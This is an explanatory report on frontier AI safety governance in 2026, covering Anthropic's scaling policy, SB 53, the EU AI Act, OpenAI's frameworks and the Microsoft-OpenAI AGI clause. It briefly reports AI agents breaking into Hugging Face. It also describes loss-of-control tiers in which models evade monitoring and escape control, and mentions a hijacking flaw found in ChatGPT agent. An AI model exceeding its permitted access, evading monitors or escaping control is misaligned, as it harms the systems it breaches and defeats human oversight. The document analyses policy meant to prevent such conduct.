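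The company also said that government action on AI safety had been slow and that attention had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth. Some safeguards for future models might be impossible for one company to implement alone. The highest level on RAND's security scale, for instance, is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable attackers, and RAND considers it "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

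These reasons do not all support the same change. Ambiguity had kept the thresholds from persuading outsiders, but they had still worked inside Anthropic. The company had added the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, at what it called a reasonable cost, and it credits the policy with pushing it to develop better classifiers. A rule can work under uncertainty if the safeguards it requires are not too burdensome. The stronger reason for dropping the promise to pause was the expected burden of the higher levels, especially if competitors did not have to bear it.

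Version 3.0 therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to maintain its existing protections and work towards stronger ones. Its recommendations for the industry are more demanding. For example, a developer whose model reached the AI research threshold should be able to argue convincingly that even state-backed users and its own chief executive could not use the model to cause a catastrophe.

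The rewrite also removed a passage about cyberattacks. Version 2.2 set no cyber threshold, but it listed cyber operations as an ability to keep assessing and raised the possibility of "tiered access controls or phased deployments" for models that had it. About six weeks after deleting the passage, Anthropic did something similar with Mythos Preview. Williams and Freund note that the company did not explain the removal and suggest that it may have decided such attacks were unlikely to be catastrophic.

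### Risk Reports and the Roadmap

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, the first of which was 104 pages long. Each report covers all of Anthropic's public models, and internal models that pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than the models already analysed. It must describe the threats, the evidence about each model and the safeguards, then explain why the benefits justify the remaining risk.

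A Risk Report, unlike a system card, assesses the company's overall position. Anthropic has promised to admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its contribution looks small beside that of rivals' models. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already assessed. It must do the same within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks.

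No finding in a Risk Report automatically blocks a release. Mowshowitz considers the lack of a gate before deployment the most important omission in version 3.0. A form of gate remains, because the policy requires the Responsible Scaling Officer to approve relevant releases based on the company's risk assessments, but there is no stated condition that a model must meet.

The Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Mowshowitz lists some of the original dates:

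- proposals for policymakers by 1 July 2026
- world-class internal red-teaming by 1 January 2027
- broad improvements in security by 1 July 2027

Anthropic grades its own progress and can change the goals, although it says it will try not to lower them merely because it is failing to meet them. By April 2026, it reported that it had met two goals by launching its experimental security projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Progress on the later goals, which require a level of performance rather than starting or completing a piece of work, will be better evidence of whether a public target can replace a binding rule.

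### Who decides

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report and decide how it affects development and release. They also propose changes to the policy, which Anthropic's board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body. The officer interprets unclear parts of the policy.

Under version 3.4, the Trust has several powers:

- It receives Risk Reports and regular briefings on training, evaluations and safeguards.
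- It can order an external review of all or part of a Risk Report.
- It must approve the choice of external reviewers.
- Together with the board, it must approve a Risk Report when the risks from other companies' models play a major role in the decision to proceed.

The last power is the closest the policy comes to an outside veto. It applies when Anthropic argues that its own models add little to an existing danger. In other cases, the company informs the Trust after the chief executive and the officer have approved the report. The Trust cannot veto changes to the policy, so the board could remove any of these powers after consulting the Trust.

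As another check, at least 200 employees must see each Risk Report in full. Until July 2026, everyone with regular clearance had the right to see the full report, but Anthropic decided that some details were too sensitive to share that widely as the company grew. Staff can also report suspected breaches anonymously. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

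### When outsiders must review the evidence

Anthropic must obtain an external review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model past the AI research threshold and the public version leaves out so much that readers could not judge the company's conclusions for themselves. The chief executive, the officer, the board or the Trust can each decide that the second condition applies.

Before any model reaches that threshold, only the Trust can compel an outside review. A Risk Report on a model that could find flaws in every major operating system would not require an outside review. Anthropic decides whether a model has reached the threshold, and therefore whether outsiders must check its work. The Trust's power to order a review, added in April, reduces this problem but depends on the Trust using it.

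Reviewers need experience with dangerous-capability evaluations, and neither they nor their superiors may have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff. They receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, with only legally necessary redactions, and have 30 days to comment. Anthropic asks them to publish their views on the evidence and reasoning, any disagreements, and whether the redactions were fair. Anthropic is not allowed to stop them from criticising it, but they must protect confidential information.

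When version 3.0 appeared, no Anthropic model required an external review of this kind, but Anthropic was already running pilots. The company said no established organisations or procedures existed for such work. Mowshowitz asks why Anthropic would ever not want external review, since a Risk Report does not delay a launch. Williams and Freund accept that suitable reviewers are scarce, but think Anthropic could help create them by committing to use them.

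### When competitors are less careful

Every version of the policy has let Anthropic relax its rules because of competitors under some conditions, and those conditions have become easier to meet. According to Williams and Freund, version 1.0 allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From version 2.0, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

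Version 3.0 reversed the starting point. Anthropic now begins with modest promises and takes on stronger ones in three situations.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a model past the AI research threshold, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
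| All competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it does |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Mowshowitz points out that the table omits the situation he considers most likely, in which a close competitor has weaker safeguards. Anthropic would then be free to proceed. Version 3.1 made explicit that it could also pause, but nothing would require it to. The company admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

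The argument for these clauses depends on how other developers respond to a pause. Suppose, using invented numbers, that all frontier models together create 100 units of risk a year and Anthropic's create 10 of them. A pause would remove those 10 units, but if the loss of Anthropic's research and example made the other 90 grow by more than about 11%, the world would be less safe overall. Anthropic's policy includes no estimate of the real effect, and any developer that believes it makes the industry safer could make the same argument.

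OpenAI has a similar clause, but its safeguards must stay stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind may weigh what rivals already offer when it approves a release.

### The dispute over self-revised promises

Mowshowitz argues that version 3.0 broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic had encouraged them to take its promise to pause seriously. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company said it was adopting its protocols "unilaterally" and called the promise to pause perhaps their most notable aspect. A reader of that document would not have expected the promise to depend on competitors.

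Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, acknowledges that its biggest change is the move away from implied promises to pause. Anthropic defends the change partly by arguing that the old rules distorted its judgement, because staff had a strong reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold if doing so could force the company to stop. Karnofsky thinks it helps that a Risk Report cannot block a release, because its writers have less reason to understate the danger.

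Critics can use that defence to argue that a company should not measure an ability if it cannot trust itself to do so when the result might be expensive. Mowshowitz credits this argument to another commentator and calls the outcome a failure of self-governance, though a graceful one. He also objects that a "strong argument" for safety is worth little when the company making it also judges its strength.

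Williams and Freund at first viewed the rewrite rather negatively but became more positive. They set out three choices for a company that could not meet its own standard: pause and fall behind, keep the promise on paper and use the escape clause, or drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the third because they value candour about a company's limits more than promises it would break. They were less troubled than others by the loss of the commitment to pause because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever do it.

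They still worry that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may follow its example without adopting the new reports. They add that if the real problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should press harder for regulation than it has.

Critics can also point out that versions 2.2, 3.1 and 3.3 of the policy each took effect within two weeks before Anthropic announced a major model. Anthropic revises the policy and releases models often, so some of this is bound to be coincidence, and version 3.1 made it clearer that the company could be stricter than its rules. Anthropic then withheld Mythos Preview from the public when no rule required it. That is evidence of good judgement in one case, and it supports the claim that a looser policy need not lead to looser conduct. But it gives no assurance about the next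 decision, which is what the written promise was meant to provide.

Some remedies would not require Anthropic to promise a pause. Williams and Freund suggest that it could guarantee minimum staffing or investment for the Roadmap's goals, or require the board's approval before releasing any model above a certain capability. Mowshowitz would require both the board and the Trust to approve every substantial advance. Version 3.4 still requires their approval only when the company relies on the risks created by its competitors.

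## What the law and government testers add

Anthropic's board can change the company's thresholds after consulting a trust that has no veto. Until recently, nobody outside an AI company could penalise it for breaking its own safety policy, but laws in California and the European Union have changed that for the largest developers. Government bodies in Britain and the United States also test some models before release, and in June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to limit a launch.

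### Which models the laws cover

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes it as the first frontier AI safety law in the country and a milder successor to SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The EU AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers can sign a voluntary Code of Practice that explains how to comply.

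Both laws select models mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. The EU Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ poses "systemic risk". A cluster of 30,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach the EU threshold in about ten days and the SB 53 threshold in about 96.

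A common estimate for the compute behind a language model is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of tokens it learns from. A model with 200 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens comes to 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, so it would fall under the European rules but not the Californian ones.

Compute is a general measure, so models with more of it tend to be better at most things, but the figure does not show whether a model can help someone make a virus. It also becomes less accurate as methods improve, because developers can reach the same ability with fewer operations. The EU Act allows for these limits. The European Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold as a systemic risk, and a developer can argue that its model above the threshold poses no such risk. In California, the main duties fall on developers with revenue over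 $500 million a year. Smaller developers have a lighter reporting duty, according to a bill analysis by the California State Assembly.

Crossing either line does not restrict a model. It obliges the developer to assess particular harms, and here the laws turn to domains. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model doing at least one of the following:

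- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or to do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

The second item is narrower than the companies' cyber thresholds. It may not cover a criminal who directs each step of an attack and uses the model only as a tool, even though OpenAI's High threshold is largely about such help.

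The EU Code lists four risks that every signatory must assess: CBRN weapons, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. California's definition has no equivalent to harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks their models might pose.

### OpenAI's answer to both laws

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026. The document serves as the company's required framework in California and as a public summary of the one it keeps under the EU Code. OpenAI (2026) said in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements.

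OpenAI's newer document covers the Code's four risks and uses California's figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion. Its financial threshold for harm is less than a hundredth of the Preparedness Framework's, but its capability thresholds are nearly the same. For cyber offence, tier 2 closely follows the wording of High, and tier 3 follows that of Critical. A model might well be able to contribute to a $1 billion attack before it could contribute to one a hundred times as costly. OpenAI does not explain why the same tiers suit both definitions of harm.

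The loss-of-control tiers are new, and they resemble a general intelligence scale. At tier 2, a model has roughly the impact of a human expert on complex, sustained tasks and can reliably evade several methods of detection. At tier 3, it outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods and hides so well that monitoring cannot rule out an escape from human control. Apart from evasion, these descriptions could almost define "Expert" or "Superhuman" AGI. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory. Still, they suggest that domain-specific grades and general intelligence levels are hardest to separate for loss of control, because the danger there comes from a model being good at many things at once.

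OpenAI has no tiers for manipulation. It argues that monitoring after release deals with influence campaigns better than tests before release do.

Under its release rule, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels" unless further safeguards reduce that risk enough. The company decides what is acceptable, and it records its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they would no longer be valid. METR's (2025) template for European frameworks also has a section for estimating when models will reach higher tiers. OpenAI's public summary contains no such estimates, although the full version may.

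### What happens when a company breaks its own rules

SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework, so departing from the framework violates the law. According to the California Legislature's summary, the state's Attorney General enforces the statute. The Office of Emergency Services receives reports of serious incidents and confidential summaries of the risks from models that a company uses internally.

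A company that departs from the EU Code does not automatically break the law, because the Code is voluntary. Signatories rely on it to show that they meet the Act's binding duties, so a company that ignored its own framework would have to show compliance another way. The Commission has been able to fine these developers since August 2026.

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Compute line | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
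| Who can act | The Attorney General | The European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Approval needed before release | No | No |
| Power to withdraw a model | None in the Act | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall it |

For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum European fine is €600 million. The maximum Californian fine is $1 million, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill. That would hardly deter a company that stood to lose $200 million by delaying a launch, though an official finding that the company had broken a safety law could cost it more than the fine.

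The law also exempts false or misleading statements that a developer makes in good faith and that are reasonable in the circumstances. A developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore enforces only what the company has chosen to promise. If a company writes that it "may consider" a pause, it can decide against one without violating anything. State enforcement makes firm promises more valuable, but it also gives lawyers a reason to remove them.

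New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows a similar model, with fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Illinois will require audits from 2028. Anthropic already has an outside party check each year whether it has followed its procedures, but without a legal duty it could stop.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53 came on 5 February 2026, five weeks after the law took effect, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for long programming tasks. In the system card, OpenAI called it the company's first launch treated as High in cybersecurity, but added that there was no "definitive evidence" that the model had reached the threshold. Fortune (2026) quoted Sam Altman as saying, less carefully, that it was the first model that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity".

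The dispute was about the safeguards that the Preparedness Framework requires at High against a model's own misbehaviour, such as deceiving its users or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI had added protections against malicious users. Its developer guide, *Cyber Safety*, says that it trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and used classifiers to send suspicious ones to the weaker GPT-5.2.

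The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing the model without these safeguards. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI reads the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when a model has high cyber capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy.

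OpenAI's reading makes sense as safety policy, since a model that cannot carry out a long plan can do less damage on its own, but it is less convincing as an interpretation of a published rule. OpenAI set out the condition in the model's system card, so the public learned of this reading only when the model was already on sale. If a developer can add a condition that its framework lacks at launch, the framework constrains it very little. OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by amending the framework first and publishing its reasons.

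The Attorney General does not appear to have taken any public action over the model, so it is still unsettled whether OpenAI broke its framework, whether a reasonable misreading would excuse it, and how a court would treat ambiguous wording that the defendant wrote.

The Midas Project made another similar complaint in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Its founder told Fortune (2026) that, on a plain reading, the models involved had reached the Critical threshold. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI asked whether OpenAI disputed this and whether it would have safeguards that met the Critical standard before going further. OpenAI did not rate any model Critical until September.

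By then, OpenAI's legal position had improved. The disputed rule about misbehaviour is in the Preparedness Framework, but the company's designated framework under SB 53 is now the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which does not include that rule. A company that broke the older framework could still face a claim that it had misled the public about how it manages catastrophic risk. It would probably be harder to make the simpler claim that the company had not followed its designated framework.

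### What government testers can see and stop

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation do most of the official testing of frontier models before release. Both work by agreement with developers, which may give them unreleased models, versions that seldom refuse, or access with some safeguards turned off. For example, the UK institute tested GPT-6 Astra without its cyber classifiers, so it measured attacks that ordinary customers could not have seen.

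Neither body can block a release. If testers find something alarming, they can tell the developer, advise their government and publish the result. Their work matters most when they find a fault that the company can repair. In 2025, the US centre found a way for an attacker to take control of ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

Late publication limits what the public gains from these tests. A developer may see a result before it launches a model, while customers read about it weeks later, as happened with Astra. Testers who depend on a company's goodwill for access to its next model may also hesitate to embarrass it, though the UK institute's report on Astra was unflattering.

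The US government set out to make its testing more regular with an executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had 60 days to create classified tests of cyber ability and set a threshold. A model above that threshold would be a "covered frontier model", and its developer could choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before release.

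This order uses a domain evaluation to decide which models it covers, whereas SB 53 and the EU Act use training compute. Whether a model qualifies depends on how good it is at hacking, regardless of its size or how much compute it took to train. But because the tests are classified, outsiders cannot check where the threshold is or whether officials apply it consistently.

The order does not require a licence or approval, as Mitchell (2026) notes in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*. Another law firm, Ropes & Gray (2026), thought this understated the order's importance, because it was "voluntary in form" but set up a process for government review before release.

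### The request over GPT-5.6 Sol

The government influenced a release before its testing process was in place. Agencies had until about 1 August to prepare their tests. On 26 June, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol and two smaller models, and said it would start with a limited preview. OpenAI wrote that it had shown the government its plans and the models' abilities, and that it was restricting access "at their request" to partners whose names it had shared with officials.

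Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*, reports that about 20 organisations took part. The press described a stronger form of control than OpenAI did. Kundu (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, relays a report that Altman told staff the government would approve customers case by case. The national security concerns reportedly came from the White House Offices of the National Cyber Director and of Science and Technology Policy. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) also describes the customers as approved. If officials could object to a name, sharing a list with them may have differed little in practice from asking their permission.

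The only stated basis for the request was the voluntary order, so OpenAI could apparently have refused without breaking any law. But two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department's binding export-control order had forced Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. After seeing that, OpenAI might not have regarded the request as optional. Altman also told staff that cooperating was the quickest way to a wide release.

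OpenAI's own gate would have allowed that release. Telegraph India's *Sol searching* reports that the company had found Sol below the Critical threshold. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some parts of an attack, but did not assemble a complete one by itself. Critical models have since launched to far more people than Sol did.

Sol is therefore an awkward case for the claim about domain gates. Concern about one domain clearly restricted the release, and nothing suggests that officials cared about the model's general intelligence level. But the public, and perhaps even OpenAI, had no threshold to consult beforehand, and Kundu reports that the criteria for choosing customers were unclear. OpenAI accepted the arrangement as a temporary step but said it should not become the normal way to release models, because it kept useful tools from developers, businesses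 and partners abroad.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) counted two federal interventions in five weeks, during which the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all published calls for regulation. Asking for regulation was partly in the companies' own interest, because a company can plan around a known rule more easily than around a phone call from the White House.

### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

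On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor could tell a board that managers had ignored the company's policy, which would be useful at a company without such a check. However, the accord sets no public threshold, and because it is voluntary, a company could leave with little consequence beyond bad publicity.

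Outside evaluators embedded in an AI company would get closer to its decisions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic on 12 September to embedding such evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic has since begun working with some, and OpenAI chose four organisations in November.

Outsiders who read a system card see the evidence that the company selected. An evaluator with an employee's access could look at discarded tests, read internal objections and ask why a threshold had moved. In the case of GPT-5.3-Codex, such an evaluator might have found out whether OpenAI's staff had understood the autonomy condition all along or noticed the problem shortly before launch. Evaluators could also examine a model during training, which matters after an incident like the one at Hugging Face. But the companies have promised them access without a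 veto, and confidentiality terms may limit what they can tell the public. A company can also end the arrangement as long as it remains voluntary.

### What Anthropic wants Congress to do

Anthropic made three sets of proposals in 2026, and the power that it would give the government changed considerably between them.

| | June framework | October draft bill | 30 November principles |
|---|---|---|---|
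| Harms | Biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control, and AI that speeds up AI development | A biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control | Biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other risks to national security |
| What the government could block | Deployments that pose catastrophic risk | Release or use, if the risk is imminent | Release, and also training or use inside the company, if the risk is unacceptable |
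| Who would decide | The government, under new legal authority | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The government, through a defined administrative process |

Quartz (2026) reports that the June framework used the EU's compute figure of 10²⁵ operations. To be covered, a developer would also have had to earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. Like the existing laws, the framework would have used general measures to determine which developers it covered and specific domains to determine what they had to test.

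The October draft set a high bar for blocking a model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says the government would need to find a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. California's SB 53 uses roughly the same figures to decide which risks a company must assess, whereas the draft used them to decide when a court could stop a model. The draft also reversed the burden of proof in Anthropic's own 2025 policy, so it would have been almost impossible to block Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic could neither clear nor prove dangerous.

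Outside evaluators would have had to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Developers could have paid them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* adds that the draft barred every other federal department and official from suspending a model. Under such a law, officials might have needed to persuade a judge before taking Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. That would have given customers more certainty and protected Anthropic from the kind of order that had cost it nearly three weeks of sales.

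Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in the House of Representatives. The FRONTIER Act would let the government halt dangerous models, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz objected most to the draft's override of state laws, because the federal standard it offered in return was not strong. Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the text was a partial translation of the June framework and that the company would revise the passage on state laws.

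On 30 November, Amodei went much further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) lists the five elements of his proposal: risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators with employee-like access, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier. Government agencies or licensed organisations would carry out the tests.

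Three of the changes directly affect gates. Assessments would come before training or internal use as well as before release, so the rules would cover a model like the one that attacked Hugging Face. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to help build its successors. The government could also stop training or deployment when a model's abilities passed set limits without a matching improvement in safeguards, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). This rule resembles the promise to pause that Anthropic dropped in February, except that the government would enforce it and competitors would have to obey it too.

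Anthropic has adopted weaker versions for itself. It plans to try a 14-day waiting period. For a company that released a new model every 120 days, that would be about 12% of the cycle, compared with between half and three quarters for the proposed legal wait. Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

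The essay has critics on several sides. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, who wants to ban AI that is "too powerful for humans to control" instead of slowing it down. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an opinion column, argues that the outside auditors would come from a movement with close financial and personal ties to Anthropic. Although the column assumes bad motives throughout, a law would still need strict conflict-of-interest rules, because few people can test frontier models and many of them have worked with the developers. Government licensing would help only if the licensing body had enough expertise to tell good evaluators from those who are merely friendly to developers.

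The essay also addresses one complaint about the October draft. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Amodei now presents his proposals as a minimum and opposes a broad override of state law. States could set stricter rules, and companies that met the federal ones would still be liable for harm they caused.

Congress had passed none of this by early December. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects the prospects for legislation to improve when Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. President Trump has argued that strict rules would help China catch up, so he could veto a bill that passes both chambers.

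## The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

Company policies and government orders have mostly tied restrictions on AI models to particular harms. The main case where a general intelligence level had real consequences is a commercial contract. For almost seven years, some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI.

### The original arrangement

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019. OpenAI needed the money for computing power but did not want to give up the rights to everything it might later build. In its announcement that July, quoted in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI said it planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". OpenAI later stated on a page about its corporate structure, quoted in Fortune (2024), that its board would determine when it had attained AGI,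 and that Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would not cover such a system. If the board had declared a new model to be AGI in 2024, Microsoft could have kept selling GPT-4 but would have had no right to the new model.

There are two known definitions of AGI in the arrangement, and the evidence for them differs.

| Definition | Where it appears | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "Highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | Public document |
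| Almost the same words, in the singular | The 2019 contract | Court exhibit |
| Systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion | A 2023 agreement | Press reports |

*Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that the 36-page contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's court case against Sam Altman. The account of the profit test comes from a December 2024 article in The Information, which cited documents OpenAI had given investors. Futurism, citing The Wall Street Journal, calls this test "sufficient AGI" and describes it as something OpenAI could declare in addition to AGI itself. The profit test therefore probably added to the original definition rather than replacing it.

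Evidence from the trial makes the $100 billion figure more plausible. California Insider describes a Microsoft board memo from January 2023 that set a target return of $92 billion on an investment of $13 billion. The target would rise with inflation and by a further 20% a year from 2025. Even without inflation, four 20% increases would bring it to about $191 billion (92 × 1.2⁴). If, as reported, the profit test followed the investors' maximum returns, the profit required to count as AGI would have roughly doubled in four years, regardless of what any model could do.

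### A bargaining tool

Before October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide that it had reached AGI. Observers saw this as a way for OpenAI to end or change Microsoft's rights, and Microsoft reportedly feared a premature declaration (Fortune, 2025). According to Futurism, some Microsoft executives had thought the clause "arbitrary and unenforceable" from the start, but Microsoft accepted it in 2019 because it was so far behind in AI.

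OpenAI executives reportedly discussed declaring AGI on the basis of a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. Programming is one occupation, so such an agent would hardly outperform people at most economically valuable work. Microsoft could have sued over such a declaration, but a lawsuit would have been long and its outcome uncertain. Slashdot's *What is AGI?* quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who in February 2025 dismissed self-proclaimed AGI milestones as "nonsensical benchmark hacking".

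OpenAI also had a reason to keep the term "AGI" vague. Its researchers had written a paper, "Five Levels of General AI Capabilities", and in late 2024 the company hired a copy editor to finish it. eDiscovery Today's *Definition of Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) relays a WIRED report that OpenAI held the paper back, partly because of its partnership with Microsoft. WIRED's unnamed sources thought specific claims about future abilities could have made it harder for OpenAI to declare AGI later.

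### The revision of October 2025

By autumn 2025, OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to restructure its for-profit business. According to *OpenAI has an AGI problem*, OpenAI could lose up to $10 billion in funding if it did not finish by the end of the year. Microsoft (2025) announced the new terms on 28 October. It took a stake of about 27% in the restructured company. OpenAI could no longer decide alone whether it had reached AGI, because an independent expert panel would verify any declaration it made.

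Microsoft's licence for models and products now ran through 2032 and included models built after AGI. This removed the largest consequence of the original clause. Verified AGI would still have ended three other benefits for Microsoft:

- its exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property and to offering OpenAI's models through an API (a connection for other companies' software) on Azure, its cloud service
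- its share of OpenAI's revenue
- its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise end after 2030

The research rights covered models that OpenAI meant only for internal use or research. They did not cover model weights or architecture, to which Microsoft kept rights under its longer licence.

Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before OpenAI declared AGI, it had to stay within training compute limits well above the size of the largest systems of the time. The announcement did not define AGI, name the panel's members or explain who would choose them.

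### What changed in 2026

On 27 February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement, which Willison quotes, that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. Microsoft (2026) announced another amendment on 27 April.

| Subject | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licence for models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, non-exclusive |
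| Where OpenAI may sell its products | API products on Azure only, until AGI | On any cloud |
| OpenAI's revenue share to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, with a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" |
| Research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever is first | No mention |
| The expert panel | Verifies a declaration of AGI | No mention |

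*OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* gives the revenue share as 20%, and GeekWire cites a report by The Information that the cap is $38 billion. The companies' announcement contains neither figure.

AGI therefore no longer affects exclusivity or payments. Willison concluded that the clause was dead "as far as I can tell", and Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026), a Brazilian news report, stated that the panel no longer existed. The companies' written statements confirm neither claim, and they leave open whether a finding of AGI would still end Microsoft's access to research methods before 2030 and whether the limits on Microsoft's own AGI work still apply.

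Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave the most direct answer at the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. According to The New Stack's account of the briefing, which Siegler quotes, a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. Brockman replied that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Taken at face value, his answer also covers the research rights, so probably no trigger survives. But this was a spoken remark by one of the two parties, and the amended contract could retain some part of the trigger that he did not have in mind.

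### Why Astra set nothing in motion

Brockman told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, and he ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI did not formally claim AGI in its launch materials. Days earlier, Altman had called AGI "a very poorly defined term" in a podcast interview quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*.

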